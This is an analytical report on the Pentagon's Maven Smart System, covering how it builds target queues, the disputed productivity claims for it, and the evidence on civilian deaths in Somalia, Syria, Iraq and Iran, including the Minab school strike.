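Google was an early contractor. In 2018 more than 3,000 of its employees signed a letter asking the company to stay out of "the business of war", according to Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*. The protest led Google not to renew its contract. The company also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, a promise it dropped in 2025. The project continued because the data company Palantir took over.

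Under Palantir the project became much more ambitious. Manson told Hendrix that Cukor had wanted to get around the separation between intelligence staff and the officers who run operations, and to deliver AI directly to the officers. The result was the Maven Smart System, which combines a map, a store of intelligence and a queue of targets. From descriptions by Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* and by Lyngaas, it works roughly as follows:

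1. The system takes in data from more than 150 sources, including satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and phone locations.
2. Detectors trained on millions of labelled images look for military objects. Yellow boxes mark possible targets, and blue outlines mark friendly forces and places that crews must not strike.
3. A user moves a detection into a workflow, where it becomes a candidate for attack.
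4. A program called the AI Asset Tasking Recommender proposes an aircraft or other platform, and a munition, for each target.
5. A commander decides whether to strike.

These steps run from "find" to "target" in the targeting cycle of 2015, and the original Maven detector did only the second step. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in a Palantir video that staff had previously used eight or nine separate systems and moved detections between them by hand. Much of the time saved may therefore come from connecting incompatible systems, which Weinbaum and Shanahan had wanted in 2018, and not from machine learning.

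The US military used the system in the evacuation of Kabul in 2021 and, from 2022, to supply target coordinates to Ukraine. The commander of the 18th Airborne Corps called the war there "our laboratory". The results in Ukraine were mixed because snow, dense foliage and decoys caused the software to make errors.

### A permanent programme and its official claims

By March 2026 the Maven Smart System was in every American combatant command (the headquarters that run operations in a region or a field such as cyber) and had more than 20,000 active users, four times as many as two years earlier. The Pentagon awarded a $480 million contract for it in May 2024 and a year later raised the ceiling to $1.3 billion. A $10 billion army agreement of July 2025 merged 75 existing Palantir contracts, so it does not measure spending on Maven, though press reports often include it.

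On 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg signed a memo that would make Maven a programme of record by 30 September. A programme of record has its own line in the Pentagon's long-term budget instead of being funded as an experiment. The memo gave the army control of Maven contracts and moved oversight from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to the chief digital and AI officer.

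Officials and Palantir made striking claims for the system's output, none of which outsiders have checked:

- Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then the NGA's director, said Maven could produce 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour.
- He also said that about 20 people at the 18th Airborne Corps had matched or exceeded the output of the 2,000-strong targeting cell of the 2003 invasion of Iraq.
- Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said that planning about 1,000 targets for that invasion took 50 to 100 people six months. In the war with Iran, he said, one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks.

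The claims by Whitworth and Sankar are hard to reconcile, because Whitworth compares Maven with 2,000 people and Sankar compares it with no more than 100, for the same invasion. Whitworth's comparison implies that each person became 100 times as productive. Sankar's implies a factor of at least 1,300, since 50 people working for 26 weeks on 1,000 targets spent 1.3 person-weeks on each, compared with 0.001 in Iran. The two men may have been counting different stages of the work. Both had an interest in giving a large number, and neither said what share of recommendations were wrong.

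The hourly figure describes capacity. If 20 people had to review 1,000 recommendations an hour, they would have an average of 72 seconds for each. If they were on duty all day and reviewed 1,000 in 24 hours, they would have almost 29 minutes. The software is the same in both cases, so the output claims are little evidence of how carefully anyone checks a target.

### Strikes and civilian deaths in Somalia

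In November 2026, Airwars and The Intercept published the first public attempt to compare civilian harm before and after Maven arrived. Shabibi compared the alleged American strikes that Airwars had recorded in Somalia in the two years up to December 2017 with those in the two years after. The table gives the article's totals, as reported by Bot Mutiny, and the deaths per strike calculated from them.

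| Somalia | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum count | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The headline of The Intercept's version, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, is correct about the order of events. Most of the rise came from the number of strikes, as dividing the total into two factors shows:

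79/25 ≈ (153/64) × (0.52/0.39), or 3.2 ≈ 2.4 × 1.3

If strikes had been as deadly on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. About 35 of the 54 additional deaths therefore correspond to the larger number of strikes, and 19 to more deaths per strike. A few strikes with many victims could account for those 19. The share of harmful strikes rose from about nine of 64 (one in seven) to about 32 of 153 (slightly more than one in five), but this is also weak evidence that the risk per strike increased. If that risk had not changed, chance would produce a gap at least that large roughly one time in four.

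Maven might still have caused the increase in strikes, since its purpose was to find more targets faster. But in March 2017 President Trump had designated parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities, so commanders there no longer needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be hurt. The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike. The designation came nine months before Maven, so the "before" period includes time under both the old rules and the new ones.

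A program that finds targets makes more strikes possible, but later strike counts in Somalia suggest that presidential policy mattered more than technology. According to The Nation's *Trump’s Killing Spree in Somalia*, American forces carried out 48 strikes there in Obama's eight years, 219 in Trump's first term and 51 under Biden. Strikes fell by three-quarters under Biden even though the Pentagon had Maven throughout his presidency. In Trump's second term they rose again, to at least 190 in less than a year and a half.

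It is hard to establish whether Maven contributed to the best-known civilian deaths of the period. On 1 April 2018 a drone strike near El Buur killed Luul Dahir Mohamed, aged 22, and her four-year-old daughter, Mariam, who were getting a lift in a pickup. A special operations task force had watched live video of everybody who got in, and had noted each "adult male". The military investigation, which The Intercept obtained and reported in *Secret Pentagon Investigation Found No One at Fault in Drone Strike* (2023), described observers who were confused and in some cases inexperienced, and who mistook the woman and child for a man. It found that they had followed standard procedures. Maven was built to detect people in drone video and had been in Somalia for four months, but no public record shows whether it processed this footage. If it did, it failed to prevent the mistake; otherwise, the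 deaths count against Maven in the Airwars figures even though people made the error without it.

The counts are disputed. The Intercept (2020) reported that by February 2020 the military's Africa Command had acknowledged only those two civilian deaths in more than a decade of strikes. The command's files listed seven reports of attacks in the first half of 2019 that had allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians. The number of strikes is also uncertain. The War Horse counted 33 that the command declared between 2012 and the end of Obama's presidency, and 15 more that others alleged. If Somali witnesses and journalists reported strikes more fully in the later period, some of the rise would reflect better reporting.

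A fairer comparison would take the change in Somalia and subtract the change in a second country where the rules loosened at the same time but Maven was not used. Yemen, where Trump relaxed the rules in early 2017, might serve if Maven was not in use there. A record of which strikes used Maven would be better still, but the Pentagon seldom releases this information. The Intercept's article concedes that drawing significant conclusions about AI's role in civilian harm is "nigh impossible" without it.

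Shabibi is therefore right to conclude that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm, though the same data give no good evidence that it increased harm. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the technology was critical to deterring wars and protecting civilians in them, but offered no figures.

### The vehicle at Barisha

The clearest account of Maven contributing to particular deaths concerns the October 2019 raid that killed the Islamic State's leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. American special forces attacked his compound near the Syrian village of Barisha and aimed most of their surveillance at it. About 300 metres away, a farm labourer named Barakat was on his way home from an olive press with two friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters fired on Barakat's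 vehicle, killing both friends and tearing off Barakat's right arm.

The American military rejected Barakat's claim of civilian harm. After the broadcaster NPR investigated, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results. The account of Maven's role comes from Manson's book, and the evidence that the men were civilians comes mainly from Barakat's testimony and NPR's reporting.

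On this account, the detector correctly detected a vehicle. Someone then had to judge whether it was a threat to the raid, and the software's output did not help with that. Maven brought to a commander's attention something he would otherwise have missed, during a raid, when he had very little time to find out what it was. Without the detection, the men might well have driven home. Shabibi's term for the strike, "AI-powered", is less accurate because it suggests that the machine chose the target. In 2015 almost nobody discussed the danger of a correct detection. Critics worried about false alarms, and supporters assumed that a commander who saw more would decide better.

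### A death in Iraq that nobody can trace

On the night of 2 February 2024, American aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack killed three Americans in Jordan. Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, told Bloomberg that Maven's computer vision had helped identify targets. One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. The Pentagon later accepted that it had killed a civilian and sent his family a letter of condolence.

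Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had contributed to the error. A spokesperson answered that a comprehensive investigation had found "no indication" of AI at any point in the targeting, but added that the command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. The first statement is therefore nearly worthless, because an investigation can't rule out AI without being able to establish whether the military used it. Airwars had read hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and found none that examined the technology used to select the target.

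If Central Command keeps no record linking strikes to Maven's detections, nobody, even with the highest clearance, can calculate how often those detections lead to a wrongful death. This gap is more basic than those in the oversight of 2015, when cleared officials could at least have asked the NSA for SKYNET's error rate.

### Iran and the school at Minab

The American campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026. The military hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 11,000 in the first month, an average of around 350 a day. Foreign Policy In Focus later put the total at 13,500 strikes and wrote that Maven had "supported" almost all of them, which could mean anything from finding a target to displaying it on a map. Central Command told Manson that AI had cut some processes from days or hours to as little as seconds. She reported separately that the tools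 included the Maven Smart System and Anthropic's model Claude. But Manson added that the number of strikes on the first day "doesn't have to be because of AI". The Pentagon could also have prepared many of those targets long before the war.

On the first day, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. At least 168 people died, more than 100 of them children under 12, according to UN and Iranian officials cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). Iranian figures have ranged from 155 to more than 175. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Amnesty International found from satellite images that the building had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared sometime between 2013 and 2016.

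An initial military inquiry found that American forces were probably responsible, but the Pentagon has not released a final conclusion. The Pentagon has also examined whether Maven played a part, and no investigator has published evidence that it did. In May, Lyngaas reported that AI's role was still unclear. The allegation spread as fact anyway. OECD's *US Military AI Use Causes Civilian Casualties and Raises Global Security Risks* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, attributes more than 160 deaths in Iran to an "AI-enabled target recognition error". The entry is labelled as AI-generated and cites no finding by an investigator.

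The satellite images suggest a simpler explanation, that a target list may still have described the building as part of the base. A Tomahawk normally flies to coordinates chosen beforehand, so the missile did not need to recognise anything. If the list was out of date, both a program and a human reviewer who relied on it would have approved the target. Passing one baseball card through several levels of approval has the same weakness. This explanation remains an inference until the Pentagon publishes what its planners saw.

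Even if old data caused the strike, AI could have made the mistake more likely by leaving less time to check each target. AI could also have prevented the mistake, since the NGA's change-detection software was meant to find changes such as a wall separating a building from a military base. A Lawfare article argued that the real fault was the Pentagon's "deeply flawed" process for selecting targets, whether or not AI was part of it. This is persuasive about responsibility, since the Pentagon designed that process and chose its pace. But it doesn't settle what went wrong at Minab, and the article appeared before the investigation had ended.

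### The expectations of 2015

By the military's own account, machines have sped up its decisions, as Work predicted. General Michael Kurilla, who led Central Command until 2025, said its system could handle more than 1,000 targets every 24 hours. But Work wanted speed mainly to defend against missile salvos from an equally powerful opponent, and Maven's record comes mostly from planned attacks on weaker ones. Manson told Hendrix that there has not yet been a war in which both sides use AI faster than people can think. The fear that such systems would leave no time to stop a crisis is also untested.

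Cukor hoped analysts would be able to do two or three times as much work, and officials now claim far larger gains. Analysts probably spend much less time sorting and transferring data by hand, but the saving is smaller than it appears because more detections create more decisions. According to Lyngaas, the growth in data meant more people were needed to review and approve targets and carry out missions. Work has shifted from watching video towards checking possible targets, where mistakes are more serious.

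**Human approval.** The promise that a person would approve each strike is still policy. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators in April 2026 that "AI is not making lethal decisions", and no public evidence contradicts him for Maven. It is much less certain how much scrutiny that approval involves. According to GZERO Media's *Inside the Pentagon's AI war machine*, operators increasingly click "accept" without seeing what the machine is recommending or why. Whitworth announced that by June 2026 Maven would send commanders intelligence that was "100 percent machine-generated", with "no human hands" involved. A person might then approve a strike using a report that no one else had read. The Pentagon has not published how long users spend on each of Maven's recommendations.

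A treaty based on the definition under discussion in Geneva would not cover Maven, because that definition applies only when one system both selects and attacks a target. The bans proposed in 2015 would not have covered it either.

**Civilian harm.** Some supporters still expect AI to reduce civilian deaths. *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, presents that case alongside the objection that technology cannot replace professional judgement. After nine years of operations, there is no public evidence that Maven has reduced civilian deaths. It has not been shown to make individual strikes more dangerous either, although Barisha is a plausible case.

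Better evidence would have to come largely from the Pentagon, but Hegseth closed one of the offices best placed to gather it, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which had helped the armed forces learn from strikes that harmed civilians. Some reporting continues because Congress requires it. In August 2026 Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) described a Pentagon report that accepted responsibility for those deaths, which occurred in Yemen in 2025. Such an admission establishes how many people died, but to learn whether an algorithm contributed, investigators would need to know what it had displayed, and to whom, before each strike.
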